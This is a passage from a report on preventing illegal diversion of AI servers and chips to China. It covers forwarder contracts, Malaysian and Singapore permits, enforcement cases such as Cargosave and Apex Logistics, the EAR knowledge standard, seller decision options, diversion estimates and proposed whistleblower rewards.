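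### Choosing and instructing a forwarder

BIS suggests asking whether a forwarder knows the product and the destination, has an export compliance programme and has managers who support their staff. Any salesperson can say yes to these questions, so the seller will learn more by asking when the forwarder last refused a shipment and why, and who in its Kuala Lumpur office can stop a delivery. If a partner firm handles the goods in Malaysia, the seller has to vet that firm too. The seller should screen both firms against the US lists and check whether either shares owners, directors or an address with the buyer.

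BIS also recommends a written agreement, ideally signed by both sides, with named contacts for problems. For the Johor order, it could include this instruction:

> Deliver all forty crates only to the data centre at the address below. Do not change the consignee, address or packaging, or release the crates to another carrier, without written consent from the person named below. If anyone asks you to store, split, repack or re-export the crates, or to quote for carrying them onward, stop and tell us the same day.

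The ban on redirection has to be in the contract because the airline won't enforce it. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international air freight, the shipper named on the waybill can have the cargo delivered to someone other than the original consignee, until the consignee becomes entitled to it at the destination. For a consolidated load, the forwarder is the named shipper, so it can redirect the crates without the airline contacting the server maker.

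Telling the seller about an onward booking can raise a confidentiality problem for the forwarder, because the request may come from the buyer, who is sometimes also the forwarder's customer. The sales contract should therefore allow the forwarder to tell the seller. The buyer can still use a different forwarder after delivery, so the first forwarder's promise to report onward bookings doesn't replace later checks at the site.

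Proof of delivery should come from the end user. A forwarder's tracking record may show only a time and a surname, and anyone at the gate can sign for a crate. The seller should ask the engineer named on the end-user statement to confirm the crate count and serial numbers directly, within two working days, and compare the answer with the forwarder's record. The seller can withhold part of the forwarder's fee until that confirmation arrives.

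If only thirty-six of the forty crates arrive, the airline may have put the other four on a later flight. Carriers sometimes split shipments without telling the exporter, as one company complained to BIS before the 2011 advice. The forwarder should be able to give the flight number for the missing crates the same day.

### When the buyer appoints the forwarder

In a routed export, a forwarder that changes the delivery address may be following its client's instructions. The seller may have no contract with the forwarder and may never hear about the change. An honest multinational may use its own forwarder because it has a worldwide freight contract, but the same arrangement would give a smuggler control over the goods.

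In 2011 BIS advised companies to avoid routed exports of sensitive goods unless the seller, the foreign buyer and the buyer's US agent had a long-standing and trustworthy relationship. Forwarders had complained to BIS that American companies hid behind the routed-export rules and sometimes refused to give them information. One forwarder said that exporters generally declared that goods for distributors were uncontrolled and needed no licence. The 2011 advice isn't legally binding, and following it is no defence to a violation, but BIS may take it into account when judging a company's conduct.

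For AI servers, the seller should normally insist on appointing the forwarder. On the $18 million order described earlier, air freight came to about $65,000, less than 0.4 per cent of the price. Saving on freight therefore doesn't explain why a buyer would give up the order rather than its own forwarder.

If the seller accepts the buyer's forwarder, it should keep responsibility for the licence and vet the forwarder as if it had chosen the firm itself. The seller, buyer and forwarder should all sign the delivery instruction, and the seller should see the draft export filing before the crates leave. The seller should also check who signs the forwarder's power of attorney. In a routed export, the foreign buyer grants that authority, so BIS treats it as a red flag if the forwarder demands the seller's signature instead.

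### Permits in Malaysia and Singapore

Forwarders in Malaysia must also follow Malaysian law, which since July 2025 has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* reports that companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving goods that aren't on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The notice requirement comes from a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act, which applies when a company knows or suspects that unlisted goods are for a restricted use. Officials were still deciding whether to put the chips on the list.

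Malaysia's permit rule covers chips leaving the country or passing through it, so it shouldn't affect a delivery from California to a data centre in Johor. It does apply to the request to fly the forty crates to Hong Kong on Friday. A forwarder could ask for the permit, and a customer who had planned the move lawfully would have started the paperwork weeks earlier.

A Malaysian permit doesn't replace a US licence, so the forwarder needs to see both before it books the flight. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* therefore goes too far when it says Malaysia's policy effectively makes the country an extension of US export controls.

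Singapore requires permits to export or transship goods on its own strategic list, with exemptions for some cargo that only passes through a free trade zone. Its catch-all control covers unlisted goods that a company knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's list follows international control lists rather than the American one, so a chip's US classification doesn't determine whether it needs a Singapore permit. A server may also be listed for something other than its chips, such as its encryption. The forwarder has to get the Singapore classification as well as the US one, and declare the goods and their destination truthfully.

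Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 23 August 2026 that the country would not be a channel for illegal trade but couldn't verify the full supply chain of every item in transit, according to The Business Times' *总部位于新加坡的Apex Logistics就涉嫌走私Nvidia芯片一事“全力配合”美国调查*. Wong was responding to American complaints about forced labour and tariff evasion, but the same difficulty applies to servers.

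A foreign forwarder can also face US sanctions for helping diverters, even if local law allows it. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, among other measures.

### Can forwarders police end use?

Forwarders argue that they are badly placed to judge what a customer will do with its goods. JD Supra's *Export Controls*, a 2020 article by the law firm Benesch, says forwarders don't have close contact with every party to a sale or detailed knowledge of the cargo and its possible uses. Before BIS issued its 2011 advice, two forwarders told it that they didn't know how much they had to ask to establish that a classification was correct. They also complained that they had to ask exporters repeatedly for classifications while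 some competitors didn't ask at all.

US officials answer that forwarders can't opt out of the law. In July 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, said forwarders "are expected to help uphold the law rather than subvert it". Kharon, a sanctions research firm, reports that he was commenting on the indictment of a forwarding company's president, who alledgedly declared that a mass spectrometer was going to Uzbekistan when it was going to Russia. If the allegation is true, the forwarder knew the destination and lied about it, so the case gives little guidance to an honest clerk with an incomplete invoice.

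Forwarders are right that they can't verify end use, since no shipping clerk can tell whether a cloud company in Johor will rent its servers to a customer in Shenzhen. But BIS's guidance mostly asks forwarders to check things they handle anyway, such as the classification, the consignee and the route. A request to send servers on to Hong Kong is one of the clearest warnings in the trade, and the forwarder may be the only honest company that receives the request.

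### Cargosave and other penalties

The closest completed case to an AI-server shipment involved Cargosave, a forwarder in Jamaica, New York. Between September and December 2016, it twice helped an exporter based in Iran send servers and network switches to Iran. The goods were much cheaper than AI servers, worth about $17,408 in total. They were ordinary business equipment, but they needed authorisation because of the US embargo. In BIS's *Settlement Agreement*, Cargosave admitted causing, aiding or abetting two violations.

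The maximum penalty was $356,579 for each of the two violations, which together would have been about 41 times the value of the goods. Cargosave paid no fine. BIS imposed a two-year ban on taking part in US exports but suspended it on condition that the company commit no further violations and complete compliance training within a year. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 15-Feb-2024* (2024) dates the order to 12 February 2024. Cargosave had helped investigators make two seizures and later assisted in a case against someone else. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg connects the leniency to a policy BIS announced in April 2023 of giving credit to companies that report other people's violations.

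A forwarder that loses its export privileges can no longer handle any goods subject to the EAR, which can be worse than a fine. USGoBuy, an Oregon company that forwards parcels to foreign shoppers, settled allegations in 2021 with a suspended ban on exporting. In November 2022 federal agents intercepted a controlled item on its way to USGoBuy for a customer in China, replaced it with something harmless and conspicuously labelled the box as needing an export licence. The company sent the box to China the day it arrived, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. BIS's *Commerce Department Denies Export Privileges of Package Forwarding Company USGoBuy* (2024) announced that the ban would take effect for three years.

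The largest forwarder penalty mentioned in BIS's guidance dates from 2009, when DHL paid $9,444,744 to settle a case over hundreds of shipments to Iran, Sudan and Syria and over its failure to keep proper records. The Treasury Department, which runs separate sanctions, fined the Australian logistics company Toll $6 million in 2022 over at least 2,958 payments connected with sanctioned places and people.

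BIS took little public action against forwarders in 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists $108 million in civil penalties for the year to September 2025, including $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, a software company, and none from forwarders. But in February 2025 BIS banned the Florida forwarder Apelsin Logistics, its owner Kirill Gordei, and five other companies from US exports for 180 days. It accused them of sending American goods to Russia with false papers and the help of forwarders abroad (BIS 2025). Such an order is meant to prevent further shipments and doesn't require a court to find anyone guilty.

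The criminal cases in the annual report include that of Gal Haimovich, an Israeli freight forwarder who sent aircraft parts to Russia. In February 2025, a court sentenced him to two years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to forfeit just over $2 million.

### The Apex Logistics investigation

None of those cases involved AI servers. The first AI server case against a transport company may come from BIS's investigation of Apex Logistics, a Singapore-based forwarder that belongs to the Swiss group Kuehne+Nagel. Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling*, which relies mainly on unnamed sources, reports that BIS is examining 47 shipments from 2024 that may have included Supermicro servers. Two Apex employees allegedly gave each shipment a code for hardware not subject to US export controls. Both left the company shortly after it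 learned of the investigation.

A truthful filing in 2024 could have listed servers for a genuine Malaysian user as controlled goods that needed no licence. Filing them under a code for uncontrolled goods hides them from officials who search the records for controlled ones. The invoice should have shown the classification, so a second person at Apex might have caught the error by comparing the invoice with the filing, unless the invoice was also false.

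The suspected route was another clue. The servers allegedly went from Taiwan to the United States, back across the Pacific to a country in Asia, then to Hong Kong, and finally by lorry into mainland China. A server can cross the Pacific twice for legitimate reasons, such as final assembly in California, but a forwarder that knows about both flights can ask why. BIS is concentrating on the leg from the United States to Southeast Asia.

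A person familiar with Apex's response said the company doesn't know exactly how many restricted servers it carried because it relied on codes from its customers and the two former employees. Prosecutors in other cases have described single shipments of 50 to 60 servers. If all 47 shipments were that size, the total would be between 2,350 and 2,820 servers, but nobody has published a count.

Supermicro reportedly had no direct dealings with Apex, which worked for the companies that bought the servers. A server maker in that position can't rely on the forwarder to report a changed address or an onward booking unless the maker's contract with the buyer requires such reports.

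Apex says it is cooperating fully and is committed to following the rules. It has reportedly tightened its procedures since the investigation began. Kuehne+Nagel told The Straits Times that this was an "isolated matter" and that the authorities had not contacted the parent company, according to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*. As of late August 2026, BIS had announced no charge or penalty against Apex.

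## Deciding whether to ship, hold, seek a licence or refuse

A seller with an order for 64 servers has to decide within days or weeks, usually with some questions unanswered. BIS or a court may later judge that decision by what the seller knew at the time.

### What the law counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, according to the definition BIS (2024) reproduces in its guidance on warning letters. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

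The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, has used the same test since 1988, mainly to catch companies that pay bribes through agents. The EAR adopted it in 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, sums it up as one question: "What did you really think was happening?" A sales manager's message to a colleague saying "probably China, but the papers are fine" would show that the manager thought the servers were probably going to China.

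The EAR don't define "high probability" as a percentage, so a seller who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the servers will end up in Shenzhen can't count on a court agreeing that the probability is not high.

Section 764.2(e) of the EAR prohibits going ahead with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The ban continues after delivery, so a manufacturer that learns its servers reached China illegally can't repair or upgrade them without BIS's permission. BIS treats a request for such work as a red flag if the item's licence history is doubtful.

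BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the exporter didn't realise it needed a licence, though a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. BIS may therefore penalise a deceived seller that made careful checks, but those checks help the seller argue for a small penalty or none.

BIS calls deliberate ignorance "self-blinding". Its example is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use or destination. Such a policy doesn't protect the company and usually makes the penalty worse. BIS adds that a firm may also be blinding itself if it has no procedure for passing employees' suspicions to responsible senior officials. A server maker could do this unintentionally, for example by paying commission when an order ships and giving salespeople no one to report a strange delivery address to.

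### What resolves a red flag

After asking about a red flag, the seller has to look at all the information again. According to BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, the explanation should show "the bona fides of the party and the legitimacy of the transaction". These are separate, since a cloud company in Johor with real customers and a real data centre may still be lending its name to the order.

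Further documents from the same source often fail to resolve a red flag, because a diverter can produce them almost as easily as an honest buyer can. Suppose the seller thinks diversion and an innocent mix-up are equally likely, and asks the forwarder for a letter on the end user's letterhead. If 95 per cent of honest forwarders and 90 per cent of diverters would supply one, receiving the letter lowers the chance of diversion only from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent.

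Suppose the seller instead asks the data-centre operator, at an address it found independently, to confirm the power contract. If the operator would confirm it for 80 in 100 honest orders but only 5 in 100 dishonest ones, a confirmation lowers the chance of diversion to about 6 per cent, and the lack of one raises it to about 83 per cent. These figures are invented, and a seller will never know the true ones, but it can consider how hard any document would have been for a dishonest buyer to obtain.

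The explanation must also account for the fact that raised the red flag. A bank reference shows that a forwarder can pay, but not why it is the ultimate consignee. Someone who earns nothing from the sale should write down the explanation and its supporting evidence in a paragraph or two. If the explanation depends on the customer's assurances, the flag is unresolved.

### Five possible decisions

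| What the seller has found | Decision | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| No red flag, or independent evidence that explains every one | Clear | Ships if the sale needs no licence; otherwise applies for one and ships when BIS grants it |
| A red flag that the buyer may be able to explain | Hold and ask | Stops shipment and payment, asks in writing and sets a date for the answer |
| Named parties and a plausible use, but a doubt that the seller can't settle | Apply for a licence, or refuse | Gives BIS all the facts, including the doubt, and waits |
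| No named end user, a material false statement, or a high probability of diversion | Refuse | Cancels the order and warns its other offices |
| Evidence that someone tried to divert the servers | Refuse and report | Sends BIS the names, documents and messages |

A hold must stop the warehouse from releasing the goods. If the order system releases crates automatically when payment arrives, a lorry may collect them while a lawyer is still waiting for an answer. The seller should refuse any deposit during the hold. If it has already taken one and later cancels the sale, it should take legal advice before refunding the money. It should never send the refund to a third party at the buyer's request, because this is a common way to launder money.

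A seller can leave the decision to BIS by applying for a licence, but the EAR prohibit it from concealing material facts, and officials can assess only what they see. Since November 2026 most sales to Singapore and Malaysia have needed a licence, so a seller may be applying both because the destination requires one and because it has doubts about the order. Even a routine application should describe any unresolved doubt plainly.

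### Three answers to the same question

The Singapore forwarder's $18 million order for 64 servers, supposedly for its own "AI logistics", is on hold, and the seller has asked who will run them.

In the first case, the forwarder names a cloud company in Johor. The seller finds the company's number independently and reaches an engineer there, who describes the order without prompting. The data-centre operator confirms a contract for 650 kilowatts and the date the hall will be ready. The company's owners are Malaysian, its money comes from a local bank loan, and neither it nor the data centre rents computing power to Chinese firms.

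The seller still needs an explanation for the "AI logistics" story. If the forwarder's contract with the Johor company predates the order, a salesperson may have ticked the wrong box. The seller can then clear the order, preferably by selling directly to the Johor company and paying the forwarder only to carry the crates, but it still needs a licence naming the Johor company as ultimate consignee and end user. If the company were in Osaka and none of the other controls applied, the seller could ship without a licence.

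In the second case, the forwarder names a Johor company registered eight months ago. A director answers the phone and confirms the order, but says the site is confidential. The data-centre operator named on the end-user statement doesn't reply.

This order stays on hold. The seller asks the company to sign a release so that the operator can answer, and gives it two weeks. If the operator confirms the contract, the case becomes much like the first. If the operator has never heard of the company, the end-user statement is false, and the seller should refuse the order and report it. If the operator declines to answer, National Law Review quotes the November rule as treating that as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it, so law firms' two readings of the rule are both partly right.

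If the two weeks pass with no answer, the seller should normally refuse. Applying for a licence makes sense only if the seller thinks the company may be genuine and that the government could check something the seller can't. This happened with ALX's declared customer in Singapore, but officials who receive the same limited information will often have no better evidence than the seller.

In the third case, the forwarder won't name its client, even after the seller offers a confidentiality agreement. The seller has to refuse, because it can't apply for a licence without an end user to put on the form. If the forwarder offers to take eight servers now and the rest later, the seller still has to refuse, because it doesn't know who will run the eight.

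This forwarder has refused to name its client and has told two different stories, which together are enough for a short report, although the refusal alone isn't evidence of a crime. BIS's confidential tip form generates no reply, so the seller should keep its own copy. The seller should tell the forwarder only that it couldn't complete its checks, because a detailed list of the problems would help a diverter prepare a more convincing order for another seller.

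### Records and the other sales offices

BIS asks companies that proceed after one of its warnings to keep detailed records of what they learned, how they verified it and why they concluded that the customer's conduct was justified. The same records are worth keeping for any red flag. They should include dated copies of unanswered emails and dated notes of telephone calls, which show what the seller knew when it shipped. The EAR generally require exporters to keep export records for five years. Sellers should keep records of refused orders for at least as long, because the same people may come back.

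After a company's California office refuses a forwarder, the forwarder may ask the Taipei office for the same servers or have a new reseller place the order. The company could be liable for that sale even if the Taipei salesperson had never heard of the forwarder, because what the California staff know can count as the company's knowledge.

When a company refuses an order, it should send a notice to all its offices the same day, listing the names of the forwarder, end user, directors and signatory, all addresses and telephone numbers, and the model and quantity. It should automatically block any new order with the same end user or installation site, even if the buyer's name is different. One person outside sales should have the authority to lift the block. Warning competing manufacturers is riskier because an agreement not to supply a customer can raise competition-law problems, which a report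 to BIS avoids.

### Warning letters from BIS

BIS sometimes warns companies about parties that aren't on any public list. Its 2024 guidance describes four kinds of notice.

| Notice | What BIS tells the company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | Certain foreign parties have supplied users or destinations of concern, whether or not the company has dealt with them | Look for red flags in any sale involving them, and resolve them first |
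| Project Guardian request | Watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item | Deny the order, or at least suspend it, and contact the local export enforcement office |
| "Red flag" letter | A customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it before | Find positive evidence that the customer no longer does so; otherwise refuse or apply for a licence |
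| "Is informed" letter | Specified sales now need a licence | Apply for the licence before any such sale |

The fourth is a legal requirement addressed to one company, and that company commits a violation if it ships without the licence, even if a competitor could lawfully make the same sale. The others are warnings, but ignoring them is dangerous because BIS describes a Project Guardian request or a red flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, which is very close to the wording of the definition of knowledge. If a server maker receives a red flag letter about a reseller, another signed promise from that reseller does not resolve the red flag.

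If a company ships despite an unresolved warning, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor in any later penalty. BIS counts cooperation with a Project Guardian request in the company's favour, even in an unrelated case. The first supplier list letters, in March 2024, concerned goods reaching Russia, so the absence of a letter about a Malaysian cloud company does not show whether BIS is watching it.

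### Disclosure and penalties

A seller that discovers after delivery that the servers are missing can use section 764.5 of the EAR to disclose a possible violation, first in a short notice and then, normally within 180 days, in a full account. Under the penalty guidelines BIS revised in September 2024, disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a fine, and deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company. If the evidence suggests that an employee acted wilfully, the company's lawyers also have to consider a separate disclosure to the Justice Department.

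The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure comes from Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) and still applies because, according to Baker McKenzie, the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026. For the $18 million order, the maximum would be about $36 million. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could hurt a server maker more than either fine.

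BIS rarely imposes the maximum penalty, but it did in 2026, when Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, had to pay about $252.5 million over goods that reached China through South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, and BIS also required audits and imposed a suspended export ban, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

A smaller case is closer to the problem of a hidden recipient. In April 2026 a Californian manufacturer accepted a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended, for selling about $400,000 of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) lists 18 violations, so the maximum penalty was about $6.7 million. The actual penalty was about a quarter of that, but more than four times the value of the goods.

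### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the chips that reach China illegally. The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

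Epoch estimated chip diversion using two methods. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is discovered, with a median of 25 per cent, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the chips each one handles, then allowed for sales that bypass the market, and gave about 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

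The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no obvious reason why chip smuggling should resemble either. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the documented total. Neither has been proved, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

The evidence on Megaspeed has since become harder to interpret. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that NVIDIA's audit found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. But two people who know Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may be among the 136,000.

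Other estimates use different units and periods, so they disagree less than they appear to.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
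| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | None given |

CNAS (2025), a think tank report, inspired Epoch's market method. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can exaggerate and several may list the same chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, based its own figure on that estimate.

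SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tracks production and destinations but hasn't published how many chips are involved. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million B200 chips, counting only the power used by the chips themselves. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, the total is about 830,000 chips if they are in DGX B300 servers, or 1.2 million if they are in DGX H100 servers.

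Customs records provide a separate check on the route from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the Earthmade price, the gap is enough to buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they went next.

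These uncertainties matter less to a seller's decision than they might seem. Even Epoch's lower figure is equivalent to more than 560 orders of 512 H100 chips, and a sales department had to handle each sale.

### How much checking sellers should owe

BIS calls industry the "front line of defense" and has limited means to check sales itself. Its budget for the 2025 financial year was $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. The budget rose 23 per cent the next year, and BIS planned to hire more agents, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*. The Wire China reported in March 2026 that staff had been leaving steadily since the start of 2025. The current number of enforcement agents is unconfirmed.

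For most goods, a seller may still rely on what its customer says unless it sees a red flag or the EAR expressly require an inquiry. BIS has been adding express requirements for AI chips, and the largest is a duty to learn about a data centre's own customers. It has also suspended an express requirement, the duty in red flag 29 to find out a listed owner's percentage stake. According to a note in BIS's text, that suspension ran until 9 November 2026. The extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension presumably covers this duty too, which counts against Crowell & Moring's view that the duty continues.

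The industry's main objection is that checks drive customers to foreign suppliers. In comments on a rule for chip factories, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said many customers were already switching to non-US chips because of controls. About 70 per cent of the industry's revenue comes from abroad and pays for much of its research. A former congressman makes a similar case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to control commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign makers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

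The satellite example is a good warning about controls that cover a whole product. It is a weaker argument against checking a forwarder's order, because a real cloud company can name its data centre and keep buying American chips. Huawei's sales inside China are not evidence that customers elsewhere left because a seller asked who they were.

Still, lost sales probably cost more than the checks. Suppose the seller's margin on the 64-server order is 10 per cent, or $1.8 million, and thorough checks cost $60,000. If the checks drive away one honest customer in ten, the average loss is $180,000 per order, three times the cost of the checks.

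Because of the same margin, sellers may check too little if the choice is theirs. Suppose the servers are going to China, the authorities discover one such diversion in four (Epoch's median), and in one discovered case in five they fine the seller the full value of the order. The expected fine is then $900,000, half the profit on the sale. The threat of prison or an export ban will deter many managers anyway, but a company that looked only at the fine would ship, and other people would bear the harm.

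Erich Grunewald, who wrote the IAPS brief, thinks the present checks are too weak. He observes that in the alleged cases, a little-known company usually orders far more chips than its business could use, "but gets them anyway". Commenting on Lenovo's sales to Hao Global, he also pointed out that NVIDIA's own diligence achieves little if a server maker doesn't do its part. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, likewise calls for stronger verification of intermediaries and more consistent enforcement in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

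Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, also wants more due diligence but told The Wire China that reducing smuggling to zero wouldn't be cost-effective. He doubts that schemes of a few thousand chips can supply the enormous clusters leading AI companies need. The chips may instead go to research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. But NVIDIA says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. If Heim is right, 512 chips are worth stopping even though they are a tiny fraction of China's total.

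Both men's arguments support relying mainly on the checks that burden honest buyers least. Sellers can ask every buyer of more than a few servers to name the end user, and can confirm the site with someone independent. These checks take a genuine customer a few days. Repeated inspections and detailed customer records are a much heavier burden, and sellers should reserve them for large or unusual orders. Size alone isn't a safe guide, because big schemes may be easier for investigators to discover.

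Congress may soon require location tracking of AI chips, or inventory monitoring as an alternative, through the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. The industry had called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. That became harder to argue on 30 November, when NVIDIA said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its own tracking software.

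### Rewards for people who report

Grunewald's preferred remedy is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers. They can report what sellers' checks miss, since the people who know most about a diversion are often warehouse workers, clerks and salespeople inside the operation. Someone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine. BIS would have to accept anonymous reports, decide within 60 days whether each was credible, and investigate those that were. The bill would also protect employees from retaliation.

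If BIS collected the maximum $36 million over the 64-server order, the reward would be between $3.6 million and $10.8 million, enough to tempt most members of a smuggling ring. The informant gets nothing if BIS can't collect, and IAPS concedes that small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may have no American assets and too little money to pay. The incentive is therefore strongest for employees of large server makers and distributors, which can pay.

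Critics of earlier whistleblower programmes feared false reports and staff who bypass their own compliance departments. In response, IAPS points to the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which the bill copies. Informants there must swear that their information is true, and in 2021 three-quarters of them had tried internal channels first. More tips would help little if BIS lacked the agents to follow them up, although an insider's documents could save an investigator months. An existing Treasury programme rewards some reports about illicit trade, but not those that lead only to a civil penalty from BIS.

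The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, and FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no later action on it. Eastland's report doesn't name it among the three chip bills going into the defence package. The House has until this Congress ends in early January to pass it.
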